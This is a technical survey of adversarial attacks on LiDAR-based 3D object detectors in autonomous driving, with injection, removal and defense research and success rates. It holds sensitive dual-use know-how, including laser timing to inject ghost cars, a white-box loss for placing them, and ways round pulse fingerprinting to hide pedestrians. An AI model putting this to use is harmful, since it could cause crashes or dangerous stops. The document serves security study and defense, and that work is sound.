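# Adversarial attacks on LiDAR 3D object detectors, and the defenses that check or clean their input

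## How does a LiDAR detector find objects, and where can it be attacked?

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. A scanning LiDAR on a car sweeps its beams around the vehicle ten or twenty times a second and records where each pulse hit a surface. A neural network, the detector, takes these 3D points and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", a position, a size, a heading and a confidence score. The driving software uses those boxes to decide when to brake, yield or change lanes.

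An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the detector's input that makes its output wrong. The attacker may want the car to stop for an object that does not exist, or to miss one that does. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) presented *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* as the first security study of LiDAR perception in self-driving cars, and work on defenses followed within a year. Some defenses check the input for features that no genuine scan contains. Others remove or repair the false points in the point cloud before detection, which researchers call purification.

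### From a laser pulse to a point cloud

A LiDAR fires a short pulse in a known direction and times the echo. The light covers the distance twice, so the distance is d = c·t/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. An echo from a car 20 m away arrives after about 133 nanoseconds. If it arrives 10 nanoseconds late, the sensor places the car 1.5 m too far away. The formula applies to any light the sensor detects, whoever sent it. Attackers exploit this by spoofing, which means sending false signals so that the LiDAR records points that do not match the scene or loses real ones.

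Each echo the sensor records is called a return. A return gives one point, with coordinates x, y and z and an intensity, which is the strength of the echo. The points from one sweep make up a point cloud, or frame. The Waymo Open Dataset, a large set of driving recordings described in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), averages 177,000 points per frame.

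The same sweep also fits into a grid, the range image, with one row per laser beam and one column per horizontal angle. Three formulas convert a point into its place in the grid:

- range = √(x² + y² + z²)
- azimuth (the horizontal angle) = atan2(y, x)
- inclination (the vertical angle) = atan2(z, √(x² + y²))

Each cell of a range image holds a distance. Waymo publishes two such images per sweep, because a pulse can clip the edge of one object and travel on to another, which gives two returns. The grid shows more clearly than a point cloud that a solid surface blocks whatever lies behind it in that direction. Several defenses depend on this occlusion.

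Distant objects return fewer points because the LiDAR's beams spread apart. The main Waymo LiDAR has 64 beams over a vertical field of 20 degrees and takes a reading every 0.1358 degrees as it turns. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks on Waymo recordings, reproduces this geometry. Assuming evenly spaced beams, neighboring points on a surface 10 m away are about 2.4 cm apart horizontally and 5.5 cm apart vertically, so the rear of a car 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high returns roughly 1,800 points. At 50 m both gaps are five times as wide, and the same rear returns about 73. Occlusion and the angle of the car reduce the count further, as noted in *VoxelNet* (2018), one of the first detectors to learn directly from grouped points.

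To be useful at long range or in traffic, a detector has to report cars from a few dozen points, and attackers exploit this. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of points on a real car just ahead at about 2,000, but an earlier attack by Cao and colleagues used 60 points to create a ghost object, a reported car with nothing there.

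### One frame through a detector

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that is simple enough to follow step by step and is still used as a target in attack papers. To detect cars, it first discards every point outside a block of space 70.4 m long, 80 m wide and 4 m high in front of the sensor. It then divides the ground into 16 cm squares and assigns each point to the vertical column, or pillar, above its square. A typical frame puts points in only 6,000 to 9,000 of the 220,000 possible pillars. If a pillar holds more than 100 points, the detector keeps a random 100.

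Each point enters the network as nine numbers: its three coordinates, its intensity, its offset from the average position of the pillar's points (three numbers), and its offset from the pillar's center (two). A small network turns these into 64 features. For each feature, the encoder keeps only the largest value among the pillar's points, so a single odd point can set some of the pillar's features. The encoder then places each pillar's features at its position on the ground plan, forming an image with 64 channels. An ordinary image network processes this image at three scales, which lets each location draw on information from its surroundings.

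The last layers start from template boxes, called anchors. The car anchor measures 3.9 by 1.6 by 1.5 m and is placed at every location in two orientations. For each anchor, the network outputs a confidence score and corrections to position, size and angle.

The detector discards nearly all of these candidates in two steps that take little compute. It first drops every box whose score falls below a threshold. It then keeps the highest-scoring box left, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the next. This second step is called non-maximum suppression. Many attacks work by moving scores across the threshold. An attacker can create a ghost object by raising one candidate's score above it, but hiding a car requires lowering the score of every candidate on that car below it. Lang and colleagues ran the whole detection process at 62 frames a second.

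Baidu's open-source Apollo, the driving system that Cao and colleagues attacked, follows the same outline but uses different components. A map filter removes points that lie off the road. The system then sorts the remaining points within 60 m into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and computes eight fixed statistics for each cell, such as the maximum height and the number of points. The network scores the cells, and a clustering step keeps only those with a probability above 0.5 of belonging to an obstacle, joins them into clusters, and discards clusters whose average confidence is below 0.1. A tracker links the results across frames and adds speed and turning rate before the prediction and planning modules receive them.

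Four other detectors recur in the attack literature.

- *SECOND*, by Yan, Mao and Li (2018), groups points into small 3D cells called voxels, 0.4 m high and 0.2 m on each side, and saves time by computing only where there are points. Its authors also introduced the habit of pasting recorded cars into training scans, which Zhang and colleagues connect with modern detectors' readiness to report ghosts.
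- *PIXOR*, by Yang, Luo and Urtasun (2019), flattens the scene into a bird's-eye view, a top-down image whose channels mark which 10 cm height slices contain points, and predicts a box at each pixel without anchors.
- *PV-RCNN*, by Shi, Guo and colleagues (2019), works in two stages: a voxel network proposes boxes, and a second network refines each one with features gathered around a few thousand sampled points.
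- *CenterPoint*, by Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl (2020), in *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking*, replaces anchors with a heatmap whose peaks mark the centers of objects, and computes size, heading and velocity at each peak. A second, refining stage is optional.

All five models are old by 2026 standards. Of the nine detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested, the single-frame CenterPoint had the lowest mean score on clean Waymo data, 65.7, compared with 74.9 for the best, which combines 32 frames. Much of the published work on attacks and defenses is still based on older models.

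### How researchers score detectors and attacks

Most tests use KITTI or the Waymo Open Dataset. KITTI dates from 2012, and its detection benchmark has 7,481 frames with public labels. Researchers usually train on 3,712 of these and report results on the other 3,769, using only the points within the forward camera's view. The Waymo Open Dataset is far larger, with 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each and about 12 million labeled 3D boxes, compared with 80,000 in KITTI. Its long scenes allow tests of attacks that last several seconds. Waymo's easier difficulty level covers boxes with more than five points, and its harder level includes any box with at least one. A third dataset, nuScenes, uses a sparser LiDAR with 32 beams.

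Nearly all the evidence on these attacks therefore comes from driving. *VoxelNet* lists household robots among the uses of 3D detection, and such robots may well be vulnerable to the same attacks. But a robot in a corridor works at short range, with dense points and different kinds of objects, so success rates from road scenes are a poor guide to how well the attacks would work there.

A detection counts if its box has a high enough intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. IoU is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. KITTI and Waymo both require 0.7 for cars, and Waymo requires 0.5 for pedestrians. The 0.7 threshold is strict. If a car's true box is 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide, a predicted box of the same size and heading still counts when it is half a meter too far forward, with an IoU of 3.4/4.4, or 0.77. If it is 30 cm to one side, the IoU is 1.3/1.9,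 or 0.68, and the scorer records both a false box and a missed car.

Average precision (AP) sums up a detector's performance over all confidence thresholds. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. With p(r) as the precision at recall r, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues define

AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr,

which is the area under the precision–recall curve once each dip has been filled up to the best precision available at higher recall.

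Suppose a scene has three cars and the detector reports three boxes, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The first and third boxes match real cars, the second matches nothing, and one car goes undetected. From the highest score to the lowest, precision is 1, 1/2 and 2/3, while recall is 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The average precision (AP) is 100 × (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3), or 55.6. Without the false box it would be 66.7, and if the detector also found the missing car, it would be 100. The mean AP over classes is called mAP. AP figures from different papers are not always comparable, since KITTI's older official metric samples the precision-recall curve at only 11 points.

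A detector's AP drops at longer range, where LiDAR points are sparser. On KITTI validation data, Yang and colleagues reported that PIXOR's AP for cars was 87.68 within 30 m, 60.05 between 30 and 50 m, and 21.62 between 50 and 70 m.

AP is a poor measure of attacks because one ghost directly in front of the car hardly changes an average over thousands of frames but may still cause an emergency stop. Attack papers therefore report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked cases in which the detector makes the error the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues count an injected ghost as a success if any predicted box overlaps the intended one with an IoU of at least 0.7, and a removal as a success if no predicted box overlaps the real car that much. If an attacker injects a ghost into 200 frames and the detector reports it in 150, the ASR is 75%.

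The definition of ASR affects the reported result. Suppose an attacker tries to hide 100 cars, and the detector misses 50 of them, including 20 that it would have missed anyway. The plain ASR is 50%. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, argue that this inflates the result, and they leave out objects that the detector misses on the clean scan. By their count, 30 of 80 cars disappeared, or 37.5%. (They also count a correct detection as a success for the attacker if its confidence drops below 0.15, which raises the figure.) The strict IoU rule distorts the results of both kinds of attack. It counts a real car as hidden if its box has slid 30 cm sideways, and a ghost as a failed attack if its box lands 30 cm off target, though any sensible planner would brake for either.

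### What the attacker wants, has and knows

A threat model states these assumptions, and a success rate means little without one. An attacker who wants to create a ghost will usually put it close in front of the car, where the car has to react. Cao and colleagues aimed to place theirs about 5 m ahead. In Apollo's simulator, using recorded driving data, their ghosts made a moving car brake hard and kept a car waiting at a red light from ever setting off. An attacker who wants to hide an object is instead trying to cause a collision.

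Attack methods differ in what they can physically achieve. A laser at the roadside or in a nearby vehicle can add points in an injection attack or suppress real returns in a removal attack. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that instead used electromagnetic interference to inject 16,000 points. An attacker without electronics can place objects on or near a vehicle so that the detector misses it even though the LiDAR still records its points. Many researchers only edit recorded points on a computer, adding, deleting or shifting them. These digital attacks are easy to run by the thousand and good at finding a network's weaknesses. But a LiDAR records points only along its own beams, and a program that moves points freely can produce clouds that no sensor would output, so a high success rate for digital edits is weak evidence of danger on the road.

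Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector. A white-box attacker has its architecture and weights, which a black-box attacker lacks, and can use them to compute which changes to the input would raise or lower a score. Cao and colleagues assumed white-box access, arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer the software. Sun, Cao and colleagues doubted that assumption because few companies publish their perception systems. They also showed that 20 point patterns optimized to fool one version of Apollo all failed against PointPillars and a third detector. Their own attack needs no access to the model, and neither does the roadside attacker in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, who relies on the sensor's public scan pattern.

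When testing a defense, it is safer to assume that the attacker knows as much as possible. Sun, Cao and colleagues did this by assuming white-box access to both the detector and the rest of the perception software. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense is called an adaptive attack. Testing a defense only against attacks designed without that knowledge is a weaker test.

### Where a defense can act

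There are four places to intervene between the laser pulse and the driving decision, and the information available differs at each. Only the sensor has the raw echo, with its exact timing and shape, and most of that information is lost when the echo is converted to a distance. Waymo's data keep one part of it, the elongation of the pulse beyond its normal width. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues report that a long, weak echo is a strong sign of a spurious object such as dust, fog or rain. But changing the sensor costs money, so Sun, Cao and colleagues limited their defenses to software.

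Purification cleans the point cloud before the detector runs, and can in principle help against both ghosts and hidden cars. But it processes every scan, and the overwhelming majority have not been attacked, so a filter that also deletes a few points from distant pedestrians does harm every day to protect against rare attacks. At ten sweeps a second, cleaning and detection together must take no more than 100 milliseconds per frame to keep up.

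A check on the detector's output examines a few dozen boxes instead of more than 100,000 points. It can test whether the points inside and behind each box are consistent with a solid car, which suits it to finding ghost cars. A hidden car has no box to test, so a defender must go back to the points and look for a cluster above the road that the detector has not reported, or for a gap where returns should be.

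Finally, a detector can compare a sequence of frames. A car that suddenly appears 6 m ahead, or vanishes between one sweep and the next, is suspicious, but a single frame cannot show this. An attacker can corrupt the earlier frames too, however. Zhang and colleagues simulate attacks lasting 32 frames, about 3.2 seconds. That matches the longest memory of any detector they tested, so by the end of the attack even that detector has no clean frames left to compare with.

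## How can a laser make a detector see a car that is not there?

A LiDAR that only times the light it receives cannot distinguish its own echo from another pulse at the same wavelength, so an attacker with a suitable laser can add points to its scan. If those points are arranged in the right way, the detector reports a car that is not there.

### Timing sets the distance

An attacker sets the distance of a fake point by choosing when the false pulse arrives. Shifting the arrival time by Δt moves the point by c·Δt/2, so an extra 100 nanoseconds adds 15 m. If the false pulse is stronger than the real echo, the sensor records the false distance instead of the true one.

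The simplest attack sends the LiDAR's own pulse back to it, but this can only create points no closer than the attacker. Suppose the attacker stands 20 m from the LiDAR. The pulse takes 67 nanoseconds to reach them and an instant reply takes another 67 to return, so the point appears at 20 m, and any delay moves it farther away. To make a fake car appear 6 m from the LiDAR, the false pulse has to arrive 40 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, which is before the LiDAR's pulse has reached the attacker.

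Many scanning LiDARs fire their beams in a fixed, repeating order, so an attacker who detects one pulse can predict when later ones will leave and time false echoes to match. Knowing the order also lets the attacker choose the direction of each false point, because the sensor assigns an echo to the beam it has just fired. This method fails against newer sensors that randomize their firing times.

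The attacker has less control over the width of the ghost. The turning sensor registers the false light only while it faces roughly toward the laser, so the fake points fall in a narrow slice of the scan. In the first attack on a detector, that slice was 8 degrees wide, while a car 1.6 m wide fills about 15 degrees at 6 m. The points must also lie on the sensor's own rays, each of which normally yields one point. The attack method in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* includes this limit.

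The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) measures a spoofer's ability by the number of fake points, control over their distance, pattern and 3D shape, and success against a moving vehicle. Researchers have improved all of these since 2017, but rarely in the same experiment.

### From ten points to the first ghost

Hocheol Shin and three colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology demonstrated laser spoofing in a laboratory in 2017. The Register's *Researchers blind autonomous cars by tricking LIDAR* (2017) covered the work, which also included blinding the sensor with strong light. Cao and colleagues later reproduced the spoofing and reported that it could create at most ten fake points on a single horizontal line. Shin's team could make those points appear closer to the sensor than the spoofing laser was, but ten points on a line do not resemble a car.

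Cao and colleagues tested how a detector would respond to such points. Working indoors with a 16-beam LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-16, they raised the number of fake points to about 100, of which around 60 were stable. They then digitally added the fake points to scans that Baidu's Apollo team had recorded with a 64-beam LiDAR on roads in Sunnyvale, California, and ran Apollo's perception software on the result.

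Their first three attempts did not use knowledge of the detector's inner workings. First they replayed fake points captured from the sensor, including patterns from Shin's attack. Then they moved their own patterns to 100 angles around the car. Finally they generated 100 random shapes of 160 points each, 4 to 6 m from the car. Apollo did not report a ghost in any of these tests.

They then used the network itself to choose the arrangement. For each cell of Apollo's grid, the network outputs two numbers that matter here: the probability O that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and a confidence P in the detection. Cao and colleagues minimized

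L = Σ (1 − P·O) · M,

where the sum runs over all cells and M is a weight that peaks at the spot where the attacker wants the ghost. Lowering L raises both scores around that spot, until Apollo's thresholds no longer filter the ghost out. The optimizer could not move points one by one. It could only rotate a captured pattern around the sensor, slide it nearer or farther, and stretch its height, which kept the result close to what their laser could produce.

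The researchers tried to create a ghost 2 to 8 m ahead in 300 frames sampled from a 30-second drive. An ordinary gradient-based optimizer succeeded in only 18.9% of cases on average, because L is bumpy at small scales and nearly flat at large ones. Starting the optimizer from many positions spread over the target area raised the average to 43.3%, and with 60 points the success rate reached about 75%. Apollo classified every successful ghost as a vehicle, although the attack did not specify a vehicle.

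The attack works partly because the detector can count real points from the road as part of the fake obstacle. In one successful attack, Cao and colleagues injected 20 points and Apollo reported an obstacle containing 283. The rest came from the ground. Apollo's grid reduces the heights in each cell to a couple of statistics, so the software grouped real road points with the fake ones.

The attack usually worked despite small errors. The team added the patterns that had worked to the next 15 frames, about 1.5 seconds of driving, and the patterns succeeded more than 75% of the time on average. The team also captured the fake points from the sensor five more times. Applying the same transformation to each capture gave a 90% success rate with 60 points.

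By default, Apollo needs 15 m to steer around a stationary obstacle. The fake car was too close for that, so the software planned a stop, with the speed falling from 43 km/h to zero within a second in the simulator. The simulator does not model the vehicle's physics, so this shows what Apollo planned rather than how a real car would have behaved.

The 75% figure was measured on one detector, over one short drive, with a white-box attacker. Only the fake points came from a real sensor. Cao and colleagues did not aim a laser at a car on a road, and they listed precise aiming at a moving LiDAR as the main obstacle.

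### Copying cars that really do return few points

Sun and colleagues wanted to explain how 60 points could pass for a car that should return about 2,000. Real cars also return very few points when they are far away or partly hidden behind something else, and the researchers suspected that the detectors had learned to accept a sparse cluster as a car without checking whether distance or an obstruction explained the sparseness.

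They tested this on KITTI scans with the newer Apollo 5.0, PointPillars, and PointRCNN, which works on individual points instead of a grid. They moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars to 5–8 m in front of the sensor, with nothing in between, and did the same with 100 cars more than 30 m away. All three detectors reported every moved car. The confidence score changed by less than 10% for 99.5% of the hidden cars, and by less than 7.5% for 99.5% of the distant cars.

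None of these moved cars could exist, because a solid car 6 m away with a clear line of sight would return hundreds or thousands of points from its rear and block the laser from reaching anything behind it. Sun and colleagues trace the error to two features of the networks. First, convolutional layers respond mainly to local patterns, so an object that hides a car from several meters in front may be too far away to affect the car's score. Second, the detectors are built to recognize a car equally well wherever it stands, which keeps them from learning that a nearby car should return many points.

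A black-box attacker can fake a car by injecting points that look like a partly hidden one. Sun and colleagues collected 100 sets of points from partly hidden cars in KITTI, with 5 to 200 points each, and made another 100 by simulating a LiDAR scan of a 3D car model with parts of it covered. They shifted each set to 5–8 m ahead, moved every point onto the nearest laser ray, and merged the set into about 15,000 KITTI scans. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time against all three detectors, and above 80 points the success rate leveled off at around 85%. One set of 38 points, spanning less than 5 degrees, fooled all three. They counted a success whenever the detector reported a vehicle at the target location with a score above its default threshold, which is more lenient than requiring a 0.7 overlap.

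The attack still worked about 70% of the time when the points were misplaced by around 10 cm.

Sun and colleagues then tried to fix the weakness by inserting two fake cars into each KITTI training scan and retraining PointPillars and PointRCNN. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. The networks also became worse at finding real cars with few LiDAR points, and accuracy on KITTI's hardest category, which includes heavily hidden cars, dropped by more than 10%. The team's own defenses, CARLO and SVF, instead use the occlusion patterns that the fake cars violate.

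The hardware evidence is thin. In the laboratory, Sun and colleagues raised the number of stable fake points to 200 and the width they covered to 10 degrees, but they could control positions only to about 10 cm. They produced just two car-like patterns on a real VLP-16, with 140 and 47 points. When inserted into KITTI scans, these patterns succeeded 87.7% of the time against Apollo 5.0, 98.1% against PointPillars and 74.9% against PointRCNN. A real laser can therefore draw a convincing pattern, at least indoors, but these tests don't establish whether it can do so on a passing car.

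In the same study, fake points replayed from the sensor without any planning still did poorly against PointPillars and PointRCNN, but they did much better against Apollo 5.0. The complete failure of replayed points in 2019 therefore held for the version of Apollo and the equipment tested then, but not for Apollo 5.0.

### Enough points to draw a whole car

These early attacks relied on the detector accepting a car with most of its points missing. An attacker who can inject enough points doesn't need that weakness. Sun and colleagues saw no way for software working on the point cloud to distinguish a fake car from a real one if an attacker could inject around 1,500 points in the pattern of a real car. They acknowledged this as a limit of their defenses and thought the attacked vehicle should brake in that case.

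*PLA-LiDAR* (Jin, Ji and colleagues, 2023) described a laser attack that could both create and hide objects, and some of the same researchers later put its maximum at just under 3,000 points on a VLP-16. A 64-beam sensor records about 2,000 points from a real car, but the VLP-16 records only roughly 500 from the rear of a car 6 m away, assuming a reading every 0.2 degrees, because its beams are 2 degrees apart and only about seven hit the car. On that sensor, the laser could produce several times as many points as a real car. By then, lasers could also cover a horizontal slice of the sensor's view up to about 35 degrees wide, twice what a car at 6 m needs. However, the researchers aimed by hand and worked at distances of up to 15 m, with the two vehicles moving side by side.

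*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks the sensor with electromagnetic interference instead of a laser. Wiring inside the LiDAR picks up the interference like an antenna. If the interference has the right shape, the receiving circuit produces the same electrical signal as it would for a real echo, and the sensor records a point. Because no light has to enter the lens, the attacker does not need to aim precisely, and the fake points can appear in almost every direction at once.

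On a VLP-16, this method produced more than 16,000 fake points, over five times the laser record at the same rotation speed. The points formed a circular wall around the sensor. The team also drew a pedestrian shape on the VLP-16 and on another 16-beam LiDAR, the RS-16, so the method allows some control over the shape of the fake points. However, it works from only about 4 m away, compared with more than 30 m for lasers.

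Jin and colleagues tested these attacks on real sensors, but they reported no detector success rate for the injected points. They ran detectors on attacked scans only to test range errors or hidden objects, and their moving-car experiments also tested hiding. A ring of 16,000 points might stop a car that brakes for anything solid, but a network that looks for car shapes could well ignore it, so the number of false points a sensor records does not show whether a detector will report a car.

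### A ghost wall at 60 km/h

Until 2025, attacks on moving cars were done at walking pace or with the attacker's and target's vehicles driving side by side. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues placed a spoofer beside a private test road. It automatically found and tracked an approaching LiDAR from up to 110 m away. The target car drove at 60 km/h and carried a 32-beam Velodyne VLP-32c, which has a predictable firing pattern. The team injected a ghost wall at a fixed place on the road and averaged the number of fake points at each distance.

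| Distance from the car to the wall | Average injected points | Angle the points cover |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 248 | 3.1° |
| 40–50 m | 623 | 8.1° |
| 30–40 m | 897 | 10.2° |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 | 10.4° |
| 10–20 m | 676 | 6.6° |
| 0–10 m | 410 | 4.7° |

The wall of fake points was densest at 20 to 30 m. At 25 m a car spans less than 4 degrees, so an attacker has room for a car-sized ghost. At 5 m a car spans about 18 degrees, and the fake points covered less than 5. That drop may not matter much to an attacker, because the braking distance at 60 km/h is about 20 m, not counting reaction time. A car that treats the wall as an obstacle therefore has to brake before the wall thins out. Sato and colleagues argue that hard braking would be inevitable, and that even a few frames of a ghost could cause it. They did not run a detector on these scans, so the claim depends on how the car's software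 treats 1,000 points in the road.

They tested the full chain at lower speed on a small autonomous vehicle with the same LiDAR, driven by the open-source software Autoware. The vehicle accelerated to 15 km/h on a private road at night. When the ghost wall appeared, it stopped and stayed stopped until the attack ended. This is the strongest demonstration among these injection attacks, because a real laser acted on a real sensor and a real vehicle stopped. But in this test Autoware found objects by grouping nearby points, without a neural network. Any dense group of points in the road would have stopped the vehicle, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often a trained detector would report the wall as a car.

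Injecting a fake car still requires a sensor with a predictable firing order. Sato and colleagues therefore tested injection on the older VLP-32c as the worst case, and they expect randomized timing to prevent it. Their attacks that make real objects vanish do not require predicting every pulse, and also worked on newer sensors.

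## How can a laser make a real car disappear?

A self-driving car will usually stop for a ghost object, but it may drive into a real car that it fails to detect. For this reason, *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Hau, Co and colleagues, 2021) ranks removal as more dangerous than injection, and *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xuo and Demetriou, 2026) describes this as the general view.

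Removal is also harder to carry out, because the attack has to last until the vehicle can no longer stop in time. A vehicle moving at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 32 km/h and 4 m/s² that is about 10 m, so the vehicle can still stop for a car that reappears 15 m ahead.

A laser can only add light, so it cannot block the echo from a car. But a LiDAR keeps only one or two echoes for each pulse it fires, usually the strongest, so a strong false echo displaces the true one. Depending on the attack, the false echo gives a distance that is behind the car, too close to the sensor to count, or random.

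### Moving a car's points behind it

Hau and colleagues proposed sending false echoes that arrive slightly later than the true ones. The sensor then records each affected point farther away along the same ray, behind the car, which leaves fewer points inside the car's box. They assumed the laser could move at most 200 points within a 10-degree slice, as in the laboratory tests by Sun and colleagues, and chose the points at random.

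They ran the attack only on a computer, using the KITTI validation frames. At the middle difficulty level, shifting 200 points cut the AP for cars from 78.6 to 31.1 with PointRCNN, and from 88.8 to 28.0 with Point-GNN, a detector that treats the point cloud as a graph. AP fell by a larger share for cyclists, which return fewer points, dropping from 56.3 to 9.4 with PointRCNN and from 64.4 to 3.7 with Point-GNN. Shifting only 10 laser points lowered each detector's AP for cars by more than 10.

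The simulated attack was much weaker against nearby objects, because shifting 200 points leaves about nine tenths of the points on a car just ahead in place. Its effect on pedestrians and cyclists was strongest beyond about 11 m. Hau and colleagues argue that missing a distant object still matters at high speed. The attack assumes that the attacker knows where each object is relative to the victim's sensor.

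### Returns too close to count

*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that removes the car's points altogether. LiDARs and driving software discard any return closer than a minimum distance, typically tens of centimeters, because such returns are inaccurate or come from the vehicle's own roof. The attacker sends strong false echoes timed to appear closer than that minimum. The sensor keeps the false echo instead of the true one, and the filter then deletes it, so no point remains in that direction.

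A developer can switch off the software's filter, but the sensor usually has its own, which the developer cannot change. Setting the sensor to record two returns per pulse did not help, because only the false echoes remained. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector or create a convincing shape, but must predict when the LiDAR will fire. Randomized timing therefore stops this attack, as it stops injection.

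The team tested it on a Velodyne VLP-16. Indoors, with the laser 2.5 m from the sensor, they reliably erased every point in a sector 45 degrees wide. Outdoors, they tested distances up to 10 m. The effect weakened with distance and was weaker by day than at night. In one outdoor test, with the laser 8 m away, a pedestrian walked past a stationary vehicle, 4 m in front of the LiDAR. All the pedestrian's points vanished while they crossed the attacked sector.

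In the moving test, a car drove at only about 5 km/h toward a traffic cone 5 m ahead, while a tracking system aimed the laser from the roadside. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points in 92.7% of cases, and all of them in 83.6%. Imprecise aiming caused the remaining failures.

Cao and colleagues used a simulator to test the attack at higher speed. Apollo accelerated to 32 km/h toward a stopped car or a pedestrian at a crosswalk while they erased the LiDAR points in a sector 5 or 10 degrees wide. The vehicle could hit the obstacle even when the attack hid it for only 40% of the drive. The simulation removed every point in the sector, but the real laser did not always do so.

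### Drowning the true echoes

High-frequency removal (HFR), which some members of Sato's team published in 2024, fires laser pulses at the LiDAR continuously, much faster than the sensor fires its own. Several false pulses arrive while the sensor is waiting for each echo, and if one is stronger than the true echo, the sensor calculates the distance from that pulse instead. That distance is effectively random, so the car's points scatter along their rays and its outline disappears. The attack does not depend on the LiDAR's firing order or synchronize with the sensor, so randomized timing offers no protection.

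Some newer LiDARs have a second feature, pulse fingerprinting, which manufacturers added to stop neighboring LiDARs from interfering with each other. The manufacturers don't publish the details, but Sato and colleagues infer that the sensor sends two pulses per measurement, varies the gap between them, and accepts only echoes with a matching gap. Suppose the attacker's pulses are a time T_A apart and the sensor tolerates an error of T_α in the gap. The chance that a false pair passes is then

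min(1, T_α/T_A).

If the false pulses are five times as far apart as the tolerance, the sensor accepts a false echo in one of every five measurements. Firing pulses more often raises the chance, but it also overheats the laser and weakens its pulses, so the sensor picks the true echo instead. HFR's original success rate against fingerprinting was only 2.1%.

Adaptive HFR (A-HFR), which Sato and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids most of the overheating by firing only while the sensor scans the target. The attacker detects the LiDAR's light as it sweeps past and estimates when the beam will reach the target. Firing only across a 20-degree sector, one eighteenth of a full turn, and limiting the vertical angle as well lets the laser stay off about 97% of the time. During the short periods when it is on, the laser can pulse fast enough to get past the fingerprint check.

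The team compared both attacks indoors on two LiDARs that use fingerprinting, the Hesai AT128 and the Hesai XT32, with the laser 2 m from the sensor. Within a sector 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, HFR removed at most about 20% of the points. A-HFR removed 100% on the AT128 and 96% on the XT32.

| Width of the attacked sector | Points removed, AT128 | Points removed, XT32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 97% | 97% |
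| 20° | 100% | 96% |
| 30° | 99% | 78% |
| 40° | 98% | 58% |
| 50° | 90% | 47% |
| 60° | 90% | 38% |

The rate falls with width because a wider sector gives the laser less time to cool. The XT32 requires faster pulses, so heat limits the attack sooner. Zhang and colleagues use only the AT128 column in their simulated removal attacks, which makes their attacker stronger than one facing an XT32. Extra width helps the attacker by covering aiming errors and sudden movements by the vehicle. At 12 m a car took up about 10 degrees of the scan, so even the XT32 figures leave some margin.

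### Hiding a pedestrian at 60 km/h

Sato and colleagues tested both attacks on the private road where they had injected the ghost wall. A pedestrian stood 2 m to the side of the driving lane, 10 m from the laser. A human drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof toward the pedestrian at 10 to 60 km/h, and the team ran a detector on the recorded scans. They tested HFR on a Livox Horizon, a newer LiDAR that is not among the models they identified as using fingerprinting, and A-HFR on the AT128. The table gives the attack success rates at 60 km/h, beside how often the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

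| Distance to the pedestrian | HFR success | Missed with no attack (Horizon) | A-HFR success | Missed with no attack (AT128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

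Without an attack, the detector always found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 m, but under the HFR attack it almost always missed them until the car was 20 m away, roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h. Higher speed did not make the attack less effective.

Beyond 50 m, the detector never missed the pedestrian without an attack, so the A-HFR laser caused the misses there. At 20 to 30 m, A-HFR succeeded 50% of the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian at least that often without an attack. The results therefore do not show that A-HFR hid the pedestrian at the range where braking had to begin.

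Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to scans that escape the attack. A-HFR fires during a scan only if its receiver catches the LiDAR's light, and a distant LiDAR's beams are sparse enough to miss the receiver. This explains why individual scans escape, but it fits the trend poorly, since the beams are even sparser at 60 m, where the attack succeeded every time. The researchers also expect that an attacker could use earlier scans to time the laser, so defenders should not rely on scans escaping.

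Only the slower tests used car-sized targets. In one, A-HFR hid a real car 12 m from a stationary XT32 in 98% of cases over 15 seconds, with Apollo's version of PointPillars as the detector. In the other, the Autoware vehicle that had stopped for the ghost wall, carrying the same VLP-32c, approached an inflatable model the size of an SUV at 5 km/h. It stopped 7 m short without the attack but drove into the model under HFR. Autoware was detecting objects only by grouping nearby points, so the laser must have left too few points to form a group.

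None of these experiments hid a car from a vehicle at road speed. Going from hiding a pedestrian to hiding a car looks like a small step, though, because the rear of a car spans less than 5 degrees at 20 m, well within the sector the lasers covered.

### Erased cars and unrecognized cars

A laser can make a detector miss a car either by erasing the car's points or by causing the network not to recognize the points that are still there. Erasing only some of the points often leaves a car that the network does not recognize.

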